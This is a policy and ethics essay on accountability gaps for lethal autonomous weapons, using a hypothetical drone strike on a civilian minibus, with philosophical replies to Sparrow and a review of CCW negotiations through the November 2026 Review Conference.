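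A weapon isn't in the grey area just because it is hard to predict. Himmelreich (2019) points out in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that Sparrow himself compared a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, where the commanding officer remains responsible for the decision to fire. Simpson and Müller suggest that the difference lies in whether a system can choose its own ends. The drone in the minibus case can't, because it compares warm shapes with a profile that people gave it and has no way to reconsider whether destroying trucks is worthwhile. Nothing published about the weapons in Libya or Ukraine suggests that they chose their own ends either.

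The GGE's definition, which covers the minibus drone, sets a much lower standard for autonomy than Sparrow's, so his argument would rule out few, if any, of the weapons that states are now discussing. His argument would better fit a system that revised its own objectives during a mission. But the replies to Sparrow still matter for present weapons, because careful people can use a drone with no ends of its own and still kill a minibus full of civilians.

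### Control over a risk

Himmelreich disputes the third premise, that the commander lacks control. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. In slightly different traffic, the drone would have hit a truck or nothing, so the commander didn't control whether it hit this particular minibus. But she did control whether there was a drone over the road that might hit something, and Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make her answerable for taking the risk.

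Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but this hardly excuses him. Because the killer has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The team's head may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

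A defender of Sparrow could reply that the killer's machine was certain to kill somebody, whereas the commander only made a wrongful death possible, as does anyone who sends a lorry onto a motorway. On this view, she has to answer for the launch but not for the killing, which is what Sparrow wanted someone to answer for. Himmelreich accepts that she isn't responsible for the particular strike as such, and leaves open when she would deserve blame. His reply still defeats the claim that there is nobody to call to account, because an inquiry can summon the commander, question her reasons and reject them without proof that she controlled the final dive.

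### Whether the drone decides anything

Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes a genuine decision but isn't responsible for it. If the weapon really decides, it is an agent and bears responsibility, which contradicts the fourth premise. If it doesn't, its behaviour comes from the decisions of the people who programmed and deployed it, and they are responsible, which contradicts the second and third premises. In the minibus case, "the drone decided to attack" would mean only that people had set a profile and a threshold, and that this vehicle met them.

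Against Robillard, Himmelreich assumes that something can decide in a thin sense without being responsible, as animals do. This doesn't help Sparrow much, because when a dog bites someone, people usually hold its owner responsible. A better reply is that the human decisions may not add up to a decision about this minibus. People chose the training images and the road, but nobody chose to treat a roof rack as a sign of a truck. If Robillard is right, people can't blame the machine, but it doesn't follow that any of them did wrong.

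### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow rejects the candidates one at a time, whereas Miller (2025) argues that they can be jointly responsible, like the drone crew in his example. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows if they deployed a weapon that they knew or should have known was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In another of his examples, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one when nobody can intervene. There may be a gap in legal responsibility in such a case, but Miller thinks there is arguably none in moral responsibility.

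Miller's view is hard to apply here because, on his account, joint action requires people to pursue a shared end. Everyone behind the drone shared the aim of destroying trucks, but nobody aimed to kill the passengers. They can still be jointly to blame if they took a risk they should have refused, but in the version of the case where they were careful, the risk was reasonable. In practice, each person may also consider her share of responsibility too small to do anything about. Miller proposes redesigning institutional roles so that particular posts carry particular duties, which can create responsibilities that nobody had before.

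Miller denies that there is a responsibility gap, but he still wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot override after launch. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design one instead of a supervised version. An obvious reason is that an enemy can jam the link to a human supervisor, though this explains why armies want such weapons better than it justifies using them near civilians.

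### Fair risks

Simpson and Müller first use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys killed a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If their parents could not have foreseen the killing, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But when the Lord's Resistance Army forced children to fight in Uganda, its leader, Joseph Kony, was plainly responsible for the killings. Arming someone who lacks the competence to use a weapon is at least negligent, and the same applies to arming a machine.

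This counts against the third premise only when arming the machine was wrong. For a well-tested weapon, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame, and they attack the first premise instead. An engineer may build a bridge that withstands only floods expected more often than once in 300 years, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. If a worse flood destroys the bridge, people may die through no one's fault. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that morality or law requires a "tolerance level". Somebody is at fault for a failure within that level, while the owner may owe compensation for a failure beyond it but does not deserve blame.

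One strike can't show whether a weapon meets the standard. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. A single destroyed minibus doesn't show that the drone exceeds its permitted error rate, just as a single hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug does. Investigators would need to know how many vehicles the drone had correctly left alone.

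A low death toll doesn't by itself make the risk fair. Simpson and Müller use figures adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
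| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than before. Policy G helps everyone, though unequally. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could be like G, because the attacker's soldiers would avoid the danger and the enemy's civilians would face less of it. They therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They conclude that states should regulate the weapons rather than ban them.

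However, an average can hide a policy like F. Suppose two districts have 50,000 civilians each, and human soldiers would expose every civilian to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so that 50 people would be expected to die in each district. With drones, the expected deaths would be 10 in the first district and 80 in the second, where the minibuses look more like trucks. The total falls from 100 to 90, but people in the second district are in more danger than they would be with soldiers. The first condition should therefore apply to each identifiable group. The comparison also changes if cheap drones lead an army to launch attacks that it would never have asked soldiers to carry out.

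Another objection to the first premise is that permission to kill may depend on the victim rather than the attacker. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, describes a view of just war on which a person may be liable to attack because he is responsible for an unjust threat, even if nobody can answer for attacking him. This might permit a drone to kill an enemy soldier, but the minibus passengers weren't liable to attack. Leveringhaus adds that anyone who deploys an unpredictable weapon imposes a risk on civilians, which may be reasonable or reckless. Even if the risk was reasonable, the families still have a claim to hear why somebody thought it was.

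### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In some tragic choices, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may carry the guilt for years. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that guilt. Danaher thus denies that the absence of a responsible person always makes things worse, which is an assumption behind Sparrow's first premise.

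The minibus case doesn't fit this well, because the commander was trying to avoid civilians and never had to choose between two wrongs. Deciding whether to attack a rocket launcher beside a crowded clinic comes closer. But an officer who dreads that decision may look harder for another way to stop the rockets. Relieving her of the burden might spare her some suffering without helping the people in the clinic, and it could remove a reason for restraint.

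### Four gaps after careful use

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both sides for treating responsibility as one thing. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gap as new and intractable, and Simpson and Müller "deflationists" for underestimating what AI changes. They distinguish four gaps, and the table shows how each applies to the careful version of the minibus case.

| Gap | What is missing | What remains in the minibus case |
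|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | Nobody deserves blame |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The commander can explain the launch, but perhaps nobody can explain the software's score |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their actions to a public forum | Nothing, if the army investigates and publishes; otherwise most of it |
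| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Nothing before the strike, but somebody must now deal with roof racks |

The culpability gap remains, but it isn't unique to machines. Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. A pilot who mistook the minibus for a truck after making every reasonable check would not deserve blame either. But she could tell the families what she saw and why it convinced her. With the drone, the commander can only explain why she trusted the software, so part of the moral accountability gap is new.

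People can close the gaps in public accountability and active responsibility by doing their jobs after the strike as well as before it. If the army learns about the roof rack and flies the same software over the same road next week, the next deaths will be somebody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying only on better software or new liability rules. They recommend designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, the approach behind the tracking and tracing conditions.

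After any mistake, an army would find it convenient to say that everyone had been careful. People should not accept that nobody was to blame until there has been an investigation as thorough as those into the Patriot shootdowns.

### Whom people blame

Even when nobody deserves blame, people may want to blame someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that the wish to punish may produce scapegoats. Experiments give some idea of whom people would blame.

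In 2019 Bertram Malle and two colleagues reported three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The researchers varied whether a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent made the decision. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI agent and 51% about the autonomous drone. More than 80% of these people thought that the machine or pilot should launch, but they blamed humans and machines differently depending on whether the strike was launched or cancelled. They were less ready to see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a military chain of command, which can help to justify a pilot's decision.

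About half of the respondents were therefore willing to judge the drone, although philosophers on nearly every side of this debate think it cannot be responsible. That should worry anyone who wants investigators to keep looking for the people responsible. But the surveys concerned a deliberate choice, not a classification error, and someone who blames a drone may also blame its commander.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. If people react the same way to weapons, an officer who misses a three-second chance to veto a strike will probably attract blame that belongs partly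 to the software's makers. These results describe how people assign blame but do not establish who deserves it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If someone is likely to be blamed anyway, an army might do better to decide who before it launches the weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently high-ranking officer should accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) support the idea in *Lethal Military Robots* and describe it as a "blank check". Under the proposal, the officer gives up some of her freedom in return for the prestige of her rank, and if no officer is willing to accept responsibility, the army should not deploy the weapon. The proposal targets Sparrow's third premise, since it seems less unfair to hold someone responsible if she volunteered.

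An officer who accepts responsibility in advance for an autonomous weapon's strike can fairly take on a duty to explain it, apologise to the families, correct the fault, and resign if she fails to do so. Ministers and company directors accept similar duties for mistakes they didn't make. But if she was careful, her agreement cannot make her blameworthy for the deaths. If she agreed to take the blame for a colleague's theft, she wouldn't become a thief, and punishing her would be unjust even with her consent.

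The blank check is also too broad. Like the other signatures in the chain, the officer's should refer to a particular version of the software with known error rates. Her signature also means little if she can't refuse to give it. A junior officer under orders usually can't, which is a good reason to require high rank, as Champagne and Tonkens do.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center, proposes dividing the consequences among different people. The manufacturer might pay compensation and the commander might lose a promotion, while others face criminal punishment. To choose fairly, people should imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might be either a company executive or a young lieutenant wouldn't want the lieutenant to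 take all the blame.

This arrangement is better than one signature because it reaches people who shape an attack long before launch. The article describes defence consultants whose computer simulations help determine what equipment officers will have but contain no civilians. Its thought experiment also leaves civilians out. It lists only positions held by politicians, companies and the military, so nobody has to imagine being a passenger in the minibus. Someone who did might insist on an explanation and compensation regardless of who was at fault, and might reject some missions altogether.

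### A ban, stricter control or a signature

A ban would be the right response to weapons of the kind Sparrow imagined, and states don't need to wait until someone builds one. An officer could not meaningfully accept responsibility for a machine that might choose its own ends, because she wouldn't know what she was accepting.

The responsibility gap that remains when people use today's weapons carefully doesn't justify a ban by itself. Bridges, medicines and ordinary missiles also kill people without anyone being to blame, and few people would give up all of them for that reason. But the gap is a reason for stricter control, because people have been careful only if they knew the weapon's error rate, kept its software fixed and chose a place where the risk to civilians was low. They shouldn't launch it where they can't meet these conditions, as on many public roads.

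Prior acceptance should supplement these controls. It gives the families someone to question and the officer a personal reason to read the test results. If an army used it to make up for an unknown error rate, the army would have someone to blame, but the passengers would be no safer.

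## What rule on accountability states have accepted and refused

An army can impose such controls on itself, but other armies don't have to follow them, and a new minister can drop them. A treaty could bind every state that joined it. By November 2026, states had agreed on a good deal of wording about accountability for autonomous weapons but had not agreed to any new legal duty.

### From the guiding principles to the December 2025 draft

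Governments first discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) at informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Another calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding and don't specify what a state would have to do to comply.

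Between 2024 and 2026 the GGE on LAWS spent 30 days of formal meetings working out more detailed elements for a possible instrument. Its December 2025 draft has five paragraphs on accountability. In such texts, "must" usually signals an obligation and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Verb | What the law already required | What the provision adds |
|---|---|---|---|
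| States, warring parties and individuals stay responsible for their decisions, since nobody can transfer responsibility to machines | "remain" | IHL already binds states and people, not machines | Nothing |
| States ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | "must" | Armed forces need a command that answers for its subordinates | Mention of these weapons by name |
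| States provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training | "should" | Armies have to teach their troops the law | Interfaces, and training in the weapon's limits |
| States prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction | "must" | The Geneva Conventions contain this duty | Nothing |
| States have internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may violate IHL | "must" | States have to investigate suspected war crimes | A wider range of incidents |

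The rule against transferring responsibility would stop an army from telling the minibus passengers' families that only the software was to blame. But the rule makes people responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", and nobody decided to attack the minibus. The commander would have to answer for launching the drone and the official for approving it, but neither would necessarily have to answer for the deaths.

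The draft's paragraph on the chain of command is narrower than the 2019 principle it comes from. The principle covered accountability for developing and deploying a weapon, while the draft covers individual accountability for methods of warfare that involve using one. The draft only recommends, with a "should", that states consider responsibility across the weapon's whole life, so it is weakest on people such as a developer who hid bad test results years before the attack.

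The draft only recommends the provisions that add the most to existing law. Under them, an army should give an officer a screen she can understand and teach her, for example, that the software confuses minibuses with trucks. Existing treaties don't require either measure, though both would help to make her fairly answerable for an attack.

The paragraph on investigation comes closest to creating a new duty. An army would need a way to examine any incident that *may* involve a violation of IHL, even if nobody suspected a crime. But the draft calls only for "internal" mechanisms and doesn't require an outside investigator, published findings, preserved records or anything for the victims' families. An army could also avoid the rule by calling the strike on the minibus a malfunction.

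### What Türkiye put on record

A few hours before the GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that, in her government's understanding, the elements in the text do not create new legal obligations or expand existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye takes "must" in the text to reflect duties that a given state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it doesn't accept that the paragraph on legal reviews commits it to the protocol's review procedure. It also denied that agreeing to the text meant recognising these provisions as settled customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

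Türkiye spoke only for itself, but it was right about the text's legal force. A report by a group of experts is not a treaty, so none of the provisions in the table, including the one on investigation, adds a binding duty. Türkiye's denial about customary law may matter for longer, because lawyers cite documents like this one as evidence of what states believe the law requires. Anyone who does so now must address a recorded objection.

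Türkiye added that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. This position protects its arms industry, but a state that took it after a mistaken strike could prevent investigators from finding out why the software classified a minibus as a truck.

### How the text changed before adoption

The July 2026 draft added a provision that investigators need. As the ICRC noted, it required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of those words appears in the December draft. However, the July draft dropped the December measure restricting the weapons to military objects, which the ICRC understood to mean military objectives by nature.

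In the last week of talks, delegates argued at length over whether to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate said the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. The delegate said people might instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design and settings, the planning, and the decision to activate it. Panama wanted to keep human control in the text partly because someone has to be legally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime. The new wording was in the text by the time Türkiye made its statement.

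The change is probably less serious than it looks. The ICRC's delegate told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can do by choosing the place and time carefully, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Ireland had proposed going further, so that people would remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

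A second dispute, over whether measures of control are mandatory, has more effect on accountability. The draft listed measures such as limits on area and duration. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada didn't see the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to the context. The ICRC answered that the list was already a minimum, since it set no figure for the maximum area or duration. It also joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements. On Canada's view, a commander who skipped one of the measures would not necessarily have breached anything, and an inquiry would have to show that the measure was needed in that attack.

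States also disagreed about which law the text should mention. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". The United States proposed a narrower phrase. When Robert in den Bosch presented the adopted report to the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Israel had warned that the broader wording might bring in duties from other areas of law. One of these is human rights law, which gives victims a right to a remedy. The narrower phrase doesn't clearly exclude human rights law, because many states accept that it also applies in wartime.

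Austria told the same preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that "important paragraphs" had been deleted. The paragraph numbers are consistent with this. The elements in the July draft ran from paragraph 25 to 46, but on the last evening Türkiye cited paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations, so delegates had removed at least one paragraph or merged it with another.

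RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This is hard to take literally, because a duty to check every target would have ruled out autonomous weapons, which no government expected this text to do. The report may refer to a version of a provision in the December draft, which called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Losing that provision would still matter, because it was the part of the draft that most directly required someone to make a legal judgement that an inquiry could examine.

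### Three designs for a rule

States have discussed three broad approaches. The first relies on existing law and adds recommendations for good practice. The second limits the use of all autonomous weapons. The third, the ICRC's, combines such limits with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

| Design | What investigators would have to show | The minibus case |
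|---|---|---|
| Existing law with good practice | Someone broke a general duty, such as taking feasible precautions | Hard to prove if the army can say that checking the road wasn't feasible |
| Limits on all such weapons | Someone exceeded a limit on area, time or type of target | Easier to prove if the limit is precise |
| Limits plus two bans | Someone exceeded a limit, or fielded or used a banned weapon | The ban on targeting people wouldn't apply, but the ban on unpredictable weapons might |

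Good practice can help an inquiry even if it isn't binding. Suppose every major army checks a road within ten minutes of launching a drone over it. A commander who didn't check would find it hard to argue that checking wasn't feasible. But each state would decide for itself what counts as good practice, and a state with low standards could present its carelessness as normal.

Limits make a breach easier to prove only if they are precise. The December draft asked states to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter, restrict them to military objects, and make sure that operators could deactivate them in time *and/or* that they could neutralise themselves. The minibus commander had entered a boundary and a profile for military trucks, and a drone with a reliable self-destruct mechanism would meet the third condition without a radio link. She could therefore comply with the wording of all three.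 A fourth measure would be harder for her to meet, because it requires the people responsible to be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. But an inquiry would have to argue about what "adequately" means, much as it would have argued under existing law. A treaty could avoid this by requiring each army to write down a maximum area, time and error rate for each weapon before using it. The figures wouldn't need to be the same for a ship's gun and a drone.

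The adopted elements already contain something like the first of the ICRC's bans, since the drafts prohibited using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. That rule might have kept the minibus commander's drone away from a busy road.

The second ban, proposed by the ICRC, is new. It would prohibit developing or using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ICRC fears that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, that police forces would start using them, and that armed groups or criminals would acquire or modify them. It also wants to restrict the remaining LAWS to targets that are military objectives by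 nature.

This ban would make accountability easier because a state would break the treaty by fielding a drone with a profile for "soldier", before the drone killed anyone. Investigators could establish the breach from the profile, without proving that anyone was careless. If the account of the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut is true, and the drones were searching for soldiers, the ban would have covered them. But an operator can load a different profile in minutes, so investigators would depend on records of which profile the drone carried at launch.

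The ban would not have saved the minibus, because the drone was searching for trucks, and a military truck is arguably a military objective by nature. The ICRC's proposal would also let a drone kill soldiers inside a truck but not soldiers beside it. This distinction makes some sense as protection against error, since a tank's crew must do something visible to surrender, but it fits poorly with the argument from dignity. The strongest objection to the ban is that a weapon aimed at soldiers might one day kill fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced. A treaty could schedule a review after some years and keep the ban in force until states had seen the evidence.

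The ICRC's design is the most useful to an investigator trying to establish a breach, but none of the three designs requires an army to keep flight records or show them to outsiders. Requiring both matters as much as the choice of design, because no one can be held to even a precise limit if the army has deleted the settings.

### Why some governments refuse a binding rule

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing international law applies fully to weapons with AI, and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. He also argued that the weapons could significantly reduce harm in war. Russia wanted discussion to continue in the GGE and thought taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

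The United States has taken a similar view of the law. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles that derived their prohibitions from existing IHL. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the United States prefers to let states impose their own controls in line with IHL. Türkiye said in its September statement that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Israel's concern about continuous supervision and Türkiye's about its companies' software are more specific, and a treaty could accommodate Israel's without much difficulty.

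These governments are right that IHL already applies, and a court could hold a state responsible for a careless strike without any new treaty. They are less convincing on accountability. If every state may choose its own form of control, investigators first have to find out what the state under investigation chose, which it may keep secret, and then argue that it wasn't enough. Russia's point about reducing harm is a reason to permit accurate weapons in suitable places, but it doesn't explain why a state shouldn't have to test those weapons or keep records.

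Supporters of a treaty argue that current law is too vague for weapons whose users may not know what they will hit. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine international law. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists the "erosion of accountability" among the dangers, along with unlawful killings and algorithmic bias. The three organisations also want new law before armies come to depend on the weapons. Timing seems the best of these reasons, because an army that has bought 50,000 drones will resist a rule outlawing them far more than an army still choosing a design.

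### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. A year earlier, 42 states had signed a joint statement to that effect.

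In October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny reports that they proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then presented the conference with a proposal to open negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported them in a video message asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

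On the first day Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Delegates had to continue in informal meetings. Later in the week Russia demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. The United States suggested spreading negotiations over five years, and France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

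When talks ended on Saturday 21 November, the conference had adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia had refused the word "negotiate", and the conference didn't commit itself to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be judged favourably or unfavourably, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Infocom reports that one diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

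Accounts of who opposed a binding rule differ. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately delayed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Guardian's account, relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China, Iran and Ukraine among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But France and Germany had joined the Irish call for a negotiating mandate a month earlier. France's attempt to combine binding and non-binding provisions may explain why it appears on both sides.

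Of the treaty's 128 members, 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate, and about 100 states wanted binding rules, according to reports from the conference. Either number would have been a majority in a vote, but the CCW's practice is to decide by consensus, and that determined the outcome. One determined government can stop the rest, and the others have to decide whether a weak text is better than none.

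Keeping the word "negotiate", whose loss campaigners focused on, would not have been enough to produce a treaty, because Russia could have agreed to negotiate and then blocked the result. The word "instrument" does not rule out binding law. The mandate for the CCW's 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions also called for an instrument without specifying that it would be binding, though it did use "negotiate". Antena 3 leaves out that protocol when it repeats a claim that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the new talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Those talks could still produce a protocol with real duties on accountability, but only if Russia changes its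 position or decides to allow a protocol it never joins.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. On 1 December 2025 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. An Assembly committee had approved the draft on 6 November by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The preamble, which gives reasons but requests no action, stresses the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability". The operative part calls on the CCW's members to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations".

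In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals overstate support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text neither launched negotiations nor arranged more consultations. A government that opposes binding rules could vote for it fairly comfortably. Such resolutions also aren't binding on states.

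But the Assembly can also start or finish a treaty. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. Willing states can also negotiate among themselves, as they did on cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The talks on cluster munitions took about that long.

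A treaty made this way could include duties that the consensus text lacks, such as keeping launch records, admitting outside investigators and explaining a wrong strike to the victims' families. But the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. Russia and the United States never joined the convention on cluster munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons since 2022. If the commander's state in the minibus case did not join, the passengers' families would gain no new rights against it.

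Britain and Russia both argue for staying within the CCW, which Britain calls uniquely suited to the subject, with discussions grounded in IHL. But each CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so Russia could accept a text in the talks and never be bound by it. Keeping every military power in the talks is useful if they learn from each other's testing and reviews, but it doesn't justify an indefinite delay. The 2028 date is a reasonable point for supporters to take the GGE's text elsewhere. They could start drafting the missing provisions on records and investigation now, without Russia's consent.
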